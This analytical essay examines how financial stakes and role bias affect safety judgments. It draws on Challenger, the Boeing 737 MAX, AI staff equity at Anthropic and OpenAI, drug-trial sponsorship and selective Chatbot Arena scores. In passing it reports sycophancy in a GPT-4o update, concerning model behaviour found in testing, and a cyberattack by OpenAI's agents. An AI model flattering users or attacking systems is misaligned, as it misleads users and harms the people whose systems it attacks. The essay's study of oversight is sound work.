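Thiokol's managers could overrule engineers who advised against a launch. Boeing gave some of its engineers a stronger position. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets certain employees of an aircraft manufacturer, called *authorized representatives*, check designs on its behalf. Boeing pays its representatives, but they are supposed to represent the FAA's interests while they do this work. They have a conflict of interest by the definition used in medicine, however honest they are.

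In November 2016, during the 737 MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its staff in this programme, and more than 520 people took part. A whistleblower later gave the results to Congress. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), 39 percent of the authorized representatives who responded believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80 percent of those had experienced it more than once. Staff blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and their double role.

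When members of Congress asked about the survey, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that 97 percent of employees understood how to report undue pressure. But DeFazio and Larsen, the Democrats who led the investigation, reported that 29 percent of respondents were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, so it cannot show how often pressure changed a technical decision. The FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible pressure on these employees, according to Claims Journal (2020), but only after both of the aircraft's fatal crashes.

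Those crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a false reading from a single sensor activated MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots could not regain control. The House Transportation Committee found that in June 2016 Boeing engineers had raised the possibility of false sensor readings and asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Their colleagues dismissed these concerns or failed to deal with them adequately.

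Key people also lacked information about MCAS. The committee found that the aircraft's chief project engineer had approved the system without fully understanding it. According to Business Jet Traveler, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had needed more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation, although federal guidelines assume four. Boeing did not share that result with the FAA or the airlines, and no rule required it to. FAA staff first got a complete picture of MCAS in January 2019, after the first crash.

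The FAA has a formal duty to the public, but its managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to a House committee report covered in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, and a draft FAA review agreed. The committee took this as proof that the regulations were inadequate. An engineer who checked only whether Boeing had followed each rule could have approved the aircraft in good faith.

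The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and their judgments are sometimes harsher than their evidence requires. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* points out that manufacturers almost everywhere use their own employees for certification work. Most of their aircraft are very safe, so the arrangement alone cannot explain the crashes. It probably did more harm at Boeing because the company was hurrying to compete with Airbus and wanted to limit the training pilots would need.

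In June 2018, Edward Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled Boeing's 737 MAX, told the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were skipping established procedures. Pierson recommended a temporary halt in production and admitted being hesitant to put family members on a Boeing aircraft. The first crash came less than five months later. The warning deserved a better response, but treating the crashes as proof that it was right would be hindsight bias. Pierson knew nothing about the flaws in MCAS, and the committee found no evidence that the factory's problems contributed to either crash.

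### What carries over to AI

The reversed burden of proof applies most directly to AI. An evaluator who dislikes something in a model's behaviour will often be in Boisjoly's position, with a few worrying observations and no way to calculate the risk. Normalisation of deviance can also happen at any company that keeps releasing models with known faults. Anthropic's decision to lower the failure count that would cause concern in its virus trial resembles NASA's growing tolerance for O-ring damage, although Anthropic consulted experts and published the change. Thiokol's managers also had technical arguments the night before the launch, citing tests in which O-rings had sealed even with large pieces cut out of them. A justification based on new analysis is better than one based on past luck, but outsiders may need to see the analysis to know which kind they have been given.

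Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Engineers knew what an O-ring was for, so they could recognise burnt rubber as a departure from the design. A language model has no comparable blueprint, and people can reasonably disagree about when friendliness becomes flattery, so it is harder to notice that standards have slipped. Boeing's representatives also owed a formal duty to the FAA, whereas OpenAI's account mentions no outside body that had to approve the update.

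AI companies have a big advantage over NASA, which could not recall Challenger after lift-off, because they can often withdraw a product. OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o within days. But a faulty update can reach hundreds of millions of people before it is withdrawn, and a rollback works only if the harm is visible and reversible. Georgetown Law warns that subtler sycophancy would be harder to detect. After a series of successful rollbacks, a company could also come to accept finding faults after release, which would be dangerous with a model whose first serious failure was irreversible.

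The evidence for the three cases also differs. The Challenger investigators questioned both sides under public scrutiny, and the House committee received about 600,000 pages of records, but the best source on GPT-4o is the company that released it. All three cases came to public attention because something went wrong. Launches that go well after managers overrule uneasy engineers don't prompt inquiries, so these cases show how careful people can release an unsafe system but not how often they do.

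AI companies have at least begun to discuss their unsolved problems in public. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed more cases of worrying behaviour by its models during testing and said that the industry had not solved its problems well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). NASA's engineers had been just as frank in their memos about the O-rings, but they lacked a limit fixed in advance that managers could not waive without their superiors' knowledge. The launch director testified that Challenger would not have launched that morning if the official criteria had included a 53-degree limit.

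## What do AI engineers stand to gain or lose by their safety judgments?

Engineers at the leading AI companies have a more personal stake in their safety judgments than Thiokol's managers, who had a customer to please. Much of the engineers' pay comes as shares, whose value depends partly on how soon their employer can sell its next model. When Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, many of its staff became multimillionaires, at least on paper.

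### How staff shares work

AI companies pay staff in shares mainly through *stock options* and *restricted stock units*. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, so it gains value as the market price rises above the fixed price. A restricted stock unit is a promise to deliver a share later. Both usually *vest*, meaning that employees earn them gradually by staying and lose whatever has not yet vested if they leave.

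Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 for the listing. Its filings showed about 1.8 billion staff options at an average exercise price of $2.91 and more than 1.1 billion other share awards, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). At $83 a share, the options were worth about $144 billion after subtracting the exercise price, and the other awards about $91 billion. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) gives a similar total of $232 billion, or roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees.

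Few employees are likely to hold close to that average. Early hires have far more than later ones, and former employees own some of the shares. Cameron cites estimates that up to 2,800 people at Anthropic hold more than $10 million and about 600 hold more than $100 million. If those estimates are right, the median employee has around $10 million.

Most of this wealth is still tied to the share price because of a *lock-up*, an agreement not to sell for a set time after a listing. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day, and Fore reports that they can sell another 35 percent after Anthropic announces its results for 2026. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) says the company will release the remaining locked-up shares in stages over the following year. Staff can't be sure what they will get for those shares, whose price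 fell from $111.50 at the opening to $97.17 at the end of the first day and $88.30 at the end of the second.

OpenAI has not listed its shares, so its staff mostly depend on the company to arrange sales. According to unnamed sources in a Chinese news report, 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), OpenAI recently bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at a price that valued the company at $852 billion. In October 2025, staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion.

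It also says that Anthropic's staff sold fewer shares in early 2026 than investors had reportedly wanted to buy, possibly because some expected a better price after the listing. If so, it would be harder to measure how shareholding affects safety judgments. People who are optimistic about a company tend to keep its shares, so even if large shareholders gave more reassuring judgments, their optimism might explain both the judgments and the shareholdings.

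### What a delay could cost one engineer

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic had 120,000 vested options at the average price of $2.91 and sold 12,000 on the first day. At $88.30 a share, the other 108,000 are worth about $9.2 million before tax. The engineer must now advise whether to release a new model immediately or spend three more months fixing a possible fault. The example needs several invented assumptions:

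- The company follows the engineer's advice.
- A delay lowers the share price by 5 percent, and the price does not recover.
- If the company releases the model now, there is a probability *p* of a serious failure that halves the share price. The delay would remove this risk.
- The engineer sells no more shares until the outcome is clear.

The delay costs the engineer 108,000 × 0.05 × $88.30, or about $477,000. Immediate release costs *p* × 108,000 × 0.5 × $88.30 on average, or about $4.8 million multiplied by *p*, the chance of failure. The two costs are equal when *p* is 10 percent. When *p* is 5 percent, immediate release leaves the engineer about $238,000 better off on average than delay. Harm to the public affects this calculation only through the share price.

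The result depends on when the engineer can sell. Suppose the engineer sells another 42,000 shares after the annual results, before any failure comes to light. A failure would then reduce the value of only 66,000 shares, and the break-even probability would rise to about 16 percent. But if the price recovers as soon as the model comes out, and the lock-up prevents the engineer from selling before then, the delay costs the engineer nothing, and the shares provide a financial reason to be cautious however small the risk.

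Options can also limit what an engineer has to lose. A recent hire might hold options to buy shares at $80, each worth $8.30 if exercised at once. If delaying a release would lower the share price by 5 percent, the delay would take $4.42 off the value of each option. A failed release that halved the share price would take off only $8.30, because nobody has to exercise a worthless option. This hire would therefore make more money from a release than a delay unless the chance of failure exceeded 53 percent.

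In practice, engineers rarely decide alone. If an engineer's advice changes the chance of a delay by only ten percentage points, the sums at stake are a tenth as large, though the break-even point stays the same. Investors might also ignore a delay or welcome it. The assumed 5 percent fall is smaller than the 9 percent that Anthropic's shares lost on their second day of trading.

It isn't always obvious which safety judgment would raise the share price. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's registration document to mean that its core business plan is to have AI build better AI. If so, an engineer who reports that a model can automate research is reporting a danger under the company's safety policy, but also good news for its investors. An engineer who owns shares might then be tempted to exaggerate the ability instead of playing it down.

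The 16 employees whom Anthropic surveyed about Claude Opus 4.6 probably held shares or options in the company. That would have given them a conflict of interest, but nothing Anthropic or METR has published shows that it changed any of their answers. To find out whether a financial stake changes people's judgments, researchers need to compare similar people with different stakes, as experiments in other professions have done.

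### Interests that involve no payment

Training and testing large models takes a lot of expensive computing power, which managers divide among teams. An engineer who delays a popular project may worry about being given less computing power for the next one. Delaying a launch could also hurt an engineer's chance of promotion if promotion depends on successful launches. Companies also control much of what their researchers may publish, and researchers who can't publish find it harder to build a reputation outside the company. These pressures are plausible, but they are much harder to quantify than the value of an engineer's shares.

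These potential gains and losses probably weigh less on the most sought-after researchers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for talent has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars and given top researchers enormous leverage over their employers. Many of them criticise company strategy openly online, with more protection than a junior engineer who has the same doubts.

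Calling a model unsafe may also mean telling friends that months of their work are not good enough. At Anthropic, friendships can also discourage an engineer from calling a model safe. Most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), and some prominent members of that community broke with the company before the listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". An engineer with friends in both groups could lose standing with colleagues by sounding worried, or with the safety community by sounding calm.

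Belief in a company's mission can bias people who care little about money. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wants to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. An engineer who believes this may count every commercial success as a gain for safety, and therefore feel no conflict when recommending a release. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Mills (2026) in *Scoop* that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

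Pledging to give shares away does not remove a financial interest in the company. Anthropic's seven co-founders each own shares worth about $20 billion and have pledged 80 percent of them to philanthropy. Each would still keep about $4 billion, and the size of the gift also depends on the share price, so someone who plans to donate the money may want the price to rise as much as someone who plans to spend it on themselves.

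### The price of dissent

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign. He later said that the equity at risk made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and should never have had a clause allowing it to. Within days, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise.

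Employees can normally keep their vested equity when they leave, but this clause gave OpenAI power over them afterwards. Former employees could praise the company freely but risked losing their equity if they criticized it, so the public could be misled even if the clause changed no one's opinion. According to Piper, the agreement even barred people from acknowledging that it existed, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they were content.

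Coxon's financial loss was more definite. Anthropic employees must stay for six months before any equity vests, and Coxon told Mills about leaving after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon said. Mills contrasts this with researchers at other companies, particularly Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably kept their vested stock.

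Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, a previous employer that could benefit from bad news about its rival Anthropic. That is also a conflict of interest, but it doesn't explain the resignation well, because Coxon's public warning was about everyone building advanced AI, including OpenAI. The post announcing the resignation drew more than 115 million views, and attention can reward people who raise alarms, just as money can reward people who play them down. Giving up the Anthropic equity is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but Coxon could still have misjudged the risk.

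Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but worried that pressure to race would lead it to skip steps in future. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, and several other colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon while still employed there, so owning shares in a company evidently does not stop everyone from speaking out.

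OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers around the start of October 2026 is harder to interpret. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, and said it dismissed them for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). By 5 October, OpenAI had not named the organisation, and the public did not know exactly what the three had shared. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. One of the researchers says he had been the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents.

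Greg Casar, a member of Congress, said that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, a policy specialist at the legal research group LawAI, declined to take a side without knowing what the fired employees had disclosed and to whom, and doubted that the law would protect this kind of disclosure. OpenAI may have fired them for exposing a danger or for giving away details that would help an attacker. Either way, their colleagues may now be more cautious about talking to independent evaluators, even when the company has invited those evaluators.

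### Interests that favour caution

Shares can also make engineers careful, as the example of the delayed release showed. A lawsuit over a harmful model could be very expensive, and OpenAI already faces such claims from eight states. The company would normally pay any damages, so most engineers would feel the loss mainly through their shares. They also have reputations to protect, although the blame for a bad release may be spread across the many people who approved it. If an AI system threatened human survival, its engineers and their families would be in danger too, though inventors have misjudged risks to their own lives before.

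These interests can also distort judgment. An engineer who expects to be blamed for an accident but not for the late release of a useful product may recommend a delay that the evidence does not justify.

Some staff have campaigned for a larger say in how their companies behave. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the petition "pacing the frontier", about controlling the speed of AI development. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. Employees say they helped cause the company's shift towards regulation, while OpenAI attributes its positions to the rapid progress of its technology. Political pressure was also rising, so it is hard to tell how much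 the campaigns achieved.

An engineer who owns shares in their employer may lose less money if the whole industry slows down than if only their company delays a model, because no competitor gets ahead. The engineer could therefore sincerely sign a petition for an industry-wide slowdown and still be reluctant to hold up their own employer's next model.

Anthropic has tried to give some power to people with no financial stake. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust, run by "financially disinterested" trustees, that generally elects a majority of the board. It also describes a class of employee shares that have no financial value but carry votes on a few matters. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Employees probably understand the models better than the trustees do, but many also stand to gain or lose millions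 of dollars depending on the share price.

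## Does a stake in the outcome change expert judgment?

If engineers who own shares in their employer rate its models as safer than other engineers do, the shares may not be the whole reason, since optimists are more likely to keep them. Suppose engineers with shares put the chance that a model is dangerous at 10 percent on average, and engineers without shares put it at 25 percent. The gap between them has two parts:

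*observed gap* = *effect of the shares* + *gap that would exist without the shares*

If the shareholders would have said 15 percent even without owning shares, the shares account for only 5 of the 15 points. But nobody can observe what they would have said. Experimenters therefore assign people to sides at random, for instance by drawing roles from a hat. In a large group, this gives each side about the same mix of optimists and pessimists, so the part of the gap due to existing differences between the groups is close to zero. Any systematic difference must then come from being on one side or the other.

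### When chance decides the side

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which pairs of people read the same case file, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. Each predicted how much a judge who had read the same file had awarded the plaintiff. Plaintiffs' predictions were on average almost twice as high as defendants'.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same case with 98 business students. The plaintiff was suing for $100,000 after a collision between a motorcycle and a car. The researchers rewarded students for accurately predicting the judge's award, which was $30,560. Even so, in the 26 pairs without special instructions, plaintiffs predicted an average of $21,783 more than defendants did. About a third of these pairs failed to settle within half an hour, although every five minutes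 of delay cost each side $5,000 in simulated legal fees.

The other 23 pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their average gap was only $4,676, and all but one pair settled. In earlier experiments, just telling people about the bias had not helped. People who were told about it expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune.

The effect on negotiations has been harder to reproduce. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people who learned their side before reading the file settled less often than people who learned it afterwards. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, found a much smaller difference in the same direction, and their Bayesian analysis favoured no effect. They nevertheless considered the replication successful. In their data, people who knew their side were biased towards it when weighing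 the legal arguments, and this bias explained the drop in settlements.

There is stronger evidence that arguing for one side changes people's predictions. In a classroom exercise described in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020), 391 law students argued a real insider-trading case before classmates playing judges. More than half of the students who argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than 20 percent of those who argued against it. The students playing judges fell in between. Most of the advocates had known their side for 40 minutes or less, and they gained nothing if it won. In two semesters, reminding half of the students to answer as neutral observers had no detectable effect.

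Practising lawyers also make predictions that favour their own side, but Spamann notes that they can choose their clients. A lawyer who thinks a company will win may be more willing to represent it. The students had no such choice, so their roles must have shaped their beliefs.

Students may not learn to correct for this with experience. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, whose work includes estimating an offender's risk of committing another crime. The researchers paid them to score the same offenders from the same files, but led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores.

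The largest difference between the two groups was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give the same offender a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 percent of the time, instead of 50 percent. Murrie and colleagues attribute the effect to only some of the experts. The experiment cannot show which side's scores were more accurate.

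Training did not prevent the bias. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* explains that the researchers had offered the experts a two-day workshop on these risk assessments in exchange for the paid work. The association's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the effect was much larger on the more subjective of the two scoring methods. If AI engineers behave similarly, a stake in the outcome should distort an overall impression of a model's safety more than it distorts an automatically graded test.

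Both sides paid the experts, so the experiment tested the effect of working for a side, not of a larger payment. The law students showed a similar bias without any payment. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that the way advisers were paid affected how often their reports endorsed their clients' valuations of a company, but did not significantly affect the advisers' private estimates. An AI company that paid its safety evaluators entirely in cash might therefore remove their financial interest in its share price but leave much of the bias from working for it.

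### What drug trials add

Medical researchers have studied much larger financial stakes, but without random assignment. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, drew on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked well (confidence interval 17 to 37 percent). At that rate, if 50 of 100 other studies reported that a product worked well, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

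The usual checks for poor methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as independent ones on most of these checks, and better on blinding (concealing who receives which treatment). But their conclusions matched their own results less often. Motivated reasoning would produce this mismatch, although the comparison rests on only six papers. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate on whether products worked and low on overall conclusions.

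Sponsorship may not have caused all of this difference, because a company may sponsor trials of drugs that really are better, or compare its drug with a weak rival. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) found that companies do both. To remove these effects, Oostrom compared antidepressant and antipsychotic trials that tested exactly the same drugs but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

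Across all the trials, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its manufacturer was a sponsor, an increase of 0.17 standard deviations from a base of 0.35. The trials were similar in length, dosage and types of patient, and adjusting for these features barely changed the result. Sponsorship was not random, so a difference that Oostrom could not observe might still explain part of the effect.

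Most of the effect came from publication bias. Trials that made the manufacturer's drug look good were more likely to be published, and including unpublished trials greatly reduced the effect. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. A researcher could therefore run every trial honestly and still contribute to a misleading body of evidence if someone else chose which trials to publish.

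Individual researchers' interests may matter too. Pacific Standard's *The Other Money Problem in Drug Trials* reports on a study in which Ahn, Keyhani and colleagues found that more than half of the lead investigators in drug trials had financial ties to the industry. Those with ties were more likely to report positive results, even after the team adjusted for who had funded the trial. Such personal ties resemble an engineer's shares more closely than company sponsorship of a trial does. But drug companies may seek out investigators who already think well of their products.

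### The best of several equal models

AI companies can also choose which results the public sees. On Chatbot Arena, a popular website for comparing language models, visitors enter a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts these votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that a few companies privately tested many variants of a model there and published the score of only one. The paper counted 27 variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

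This practice can raise a score even if all the variants are equally good and every vote is honest. Suppose *N* variants have the same true score *μ*, and each measured score differs from it by random error with standard deviation *σ*. The highest of the *N* measured scores will on average be

*μ* + *c*ₙ*σ*

where *c*ₙ depends only on the number of variants. For a bell curve, it is zero for one variant and grows slowly after that.

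Singh and colleagues' own test gives a realistic value for *σ*. They submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with margins of error of about 21 points either way. If these are 95 percent intervals, *σ* is about 21 ÷ 1.96, or 10.7 points. The expected gain from publishing only the best score is then:

| Identical variants tested | *c*ₙ | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
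| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 16 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 21 |

A 21-point gain can matter on a crowded leaderboard. Four other models ranked between the two identical copies, even though chance alone would produce a gap of at least 17 points about a quarter of the time.

In practice, the variants differ, so the winner is usually better as well as luckier. If their true scores vary as much as the measurement error does, about half of the winner's advantage is real. Arena, which runs the site, emphasised this in its reply, arguing that a good test should help companies find their best model. The blogger Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address companies' ability to pick the highest score and keep the rest private.

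Arena also disputed the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of their paper, but about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it would shrink to zero as visitors cast new votes. New votes do correct the error, because luck in earlier votes doesn't carry over to later ones, but a company can benefit from launch publicity before enough votes arrive.

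Both sides had a stake in this argument. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and they disclosed that Cohere had submitted models to the site. Arena was defending its own product. The calculation above depends on neither the simulation nor Arena's estimate, and it supports the moderate position that the advantage is real but luck alone would probably not add 100 points.

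Arena has since changed its rules. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several private variants, but Arena marks the published score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. Arena shares the scores of unreleased variants only with the company that submitted them, so the public still cannot see how many attempts preceded a high score.

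A company may also test a different version of a model from the one it releases. Meta's Maverick model reached second place on the site in April 2025, but users who tried it were less impressed. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta may have entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality". This is one disputed case, so it cannot show how often developers' scores are higher than independent ones.

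The same arithmetic applies to safety evaluations. If a company tests 27 equally safe variants for harmful answers, then releases the one with the best result and publishes only that result, the model will look safer than it is, even if nobody intended to mislead. Choosing the most alarming result, as Anthropic did with its versions of Claude Opus 4.6, has the opposite effect.

### Industry money in AI research

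Researchers have measured how common industry money is in AI research, but those figures don't measure its effect. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, examined computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52 percent) had received money directly from large technology companies at some point in their careers. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, 19 out of 33 (58 percent) had. That number rose to 32 when Abdalla and Abdalla also counted funding during the professors' training and past jobs at these companies.

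Of the 83 AI professors with known funding, 48 had received direct company money, again 58 percent. Technology companies may therefore have been funding AI research in general rather than targeting ethics researchers. Abdalla and Abdalla mention this possibility and warn that four elite universities may not represent the rest. They could not determine the funding of another 118 professors.

Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with tobacco companies, which paid for research that might shift the blame for lung cancer away from smoking. Lawsuits eventually exposed the tobacco companies' motives, but Abdalla and Abdalla have no comparable documents about technology companies' funding of universities, so they do not claim that these companies set out to influence academics. They argue that money can steer researchers' choice of questions without any such intention. Google has applied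 the same suspicion to its own critics. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that it once dismissed research by a group of them because Oracle, another technology company, had funded the group.

A larger study suggests that industry-funded work gets more attention than other AI research. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. These figures are probably too low, because they depend on what authors acknowledged. Between 2018 and 2022, 12 percent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of papers with none. Companies may fund better researchers or provide more computing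 power, so the difference does not show that industry funding led to findings that favoured the companies.

A stake in the outcome may influence which questions researchers study. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that half of the social media studies in top journals had ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these ties were undisclosed. Some reviewers and editors also had undisclosed ties. Researchers with ties tended not to study the effects of platform-wide features. They may have avoided those topics to please the companies, or companies may have preferred researchers with other interests. Either way, this gap can leave the public poorly informed even if every published result is correct.

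### How to test AI engineers themselves

None of these studies measured whether a financial stake changes an AI engineer's safety judgments. The argument that it does relies on evidence from other professions, and that evidence is stronger for the effect of working for one side than for the effect of owning shares.

An experiment like Murrie and colleagues' could test both. Researchers would give AI engineers the same file of ambiguous test results from an older model. By choosing a model that people have since studied thoroughly, the researchers would know whether it really had the dangerous ability in question. They would then randomly vary two things:

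- Half of the engineers would believe that they were advising the developer, and half that they were advising a group opposed to the model's release.
- Within each half, some would receive a flat fee, and others a bonus if the final decision went their client's way.

Each engineer would privately estimate the chance that the model had the ability, and would receive a small payment for accuracy. A difference between the two halves' estimates would show the effect of the side they advised. If the bonus widened that difference, money would have a separate effect. Because the researchers would know whether the model had the ability, they could also tell whether the developer's advisers underestimated the danger, the opponents' advisers overestimated it, or both.

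The experiment would need many participants. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 16/*d*² people in each group. That is about 22 per group for the largest effect among the forensic experts, 0.85, and 100 per group for an effect of 0.4. Detecting whether a bonus widens the gap by 0.4 would take about four times as many people in total, or 800 engineers, which may be too many to recruit.

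A bonus of a few hundred dollars is also a poor substitute for shares worth millions. An AI company could study larger stakes using sudden changes in its own valuation. Engineers who join just before a jump in the share price may gain far more from their options than colleagues who start the same job a few weeks later. If the early group consistently gave more reassuring answers about the same test results, their larger stakes would be a likely explanation. Joining dates are not random, but they probably depend less on views about safety than decisions to keep or sell shares do.

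Only the company could provide the salary records and arrange for its staff to answer in confidence. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes this as a general problem, since technology companies control the data that scientists need to study their products. Researchers would therefore need to register their plan in advance and secure the right to publish whatever they found. Otherwise the company could suppress an embarrassing result, and the published evidence on conflicts of interest would have the same publication bias that Oostrom found in drug trials.

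## Do AI developers underestimate or overestimate the dangers of their work?

Several surveys have found that AI developers expect more from AI than the public does. Most of these surveys cover what AI will be able to do rather than how dangerous it will be. An engineer who expects AI to make great scientific discoveries by 2030 may expect it to be safe or to escape human control soon afterwards.

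### What Anthropic's staff expect

In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked Anthropic's staff and US adults when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but 91 percent of the staff who answered expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. More than half the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers.

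According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, Anthropic polled its staff internally and received 1,334 answers from all departments. Many respondents were therefore probably not engineers. The company had about 5,300 employees when its shares began trading in November, which suggests that roughly a quarter replied. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer, but even if everyone who didn't reply were as doubtful as the public, about 52 percent of all staff would still expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

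The 10,980 members of the public came from an opt-in online panel, and the researchers weighted their answers to match the US population. Such a panel has no ordinary response rate and misses adults who don't use the internet. The public, unlike the staff, could also answer "don't know". Between 12 and 21 percent did so, depending on the question, and the researchers excluded them. Counting them would have lowered the 39 percent figure to between 31 and 34 percent. When the polling company repeated the questions in September, the figure rose from 39 to 44 percent.

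The survey question closest to the topic of danger was about unemployment. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The staff therefore did not seem more optimistic than the other group about how automation affects jobs.

Outside experts sound more cautious about AI's abilities, but they were asked about a more demanding milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel surveyed in April and May. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050.

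The panel predicted when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, which may be later than when AGI arrives. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute revised an earlier report after readers found an error in how it treated a similar question.

### Who worries about AI?

The institute's panel also judged whether AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years. Among experts, 57.5 percent forecast a somewhat or very positive effect, compared with 42 percent of the public and 69.8 percent of *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting events. Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

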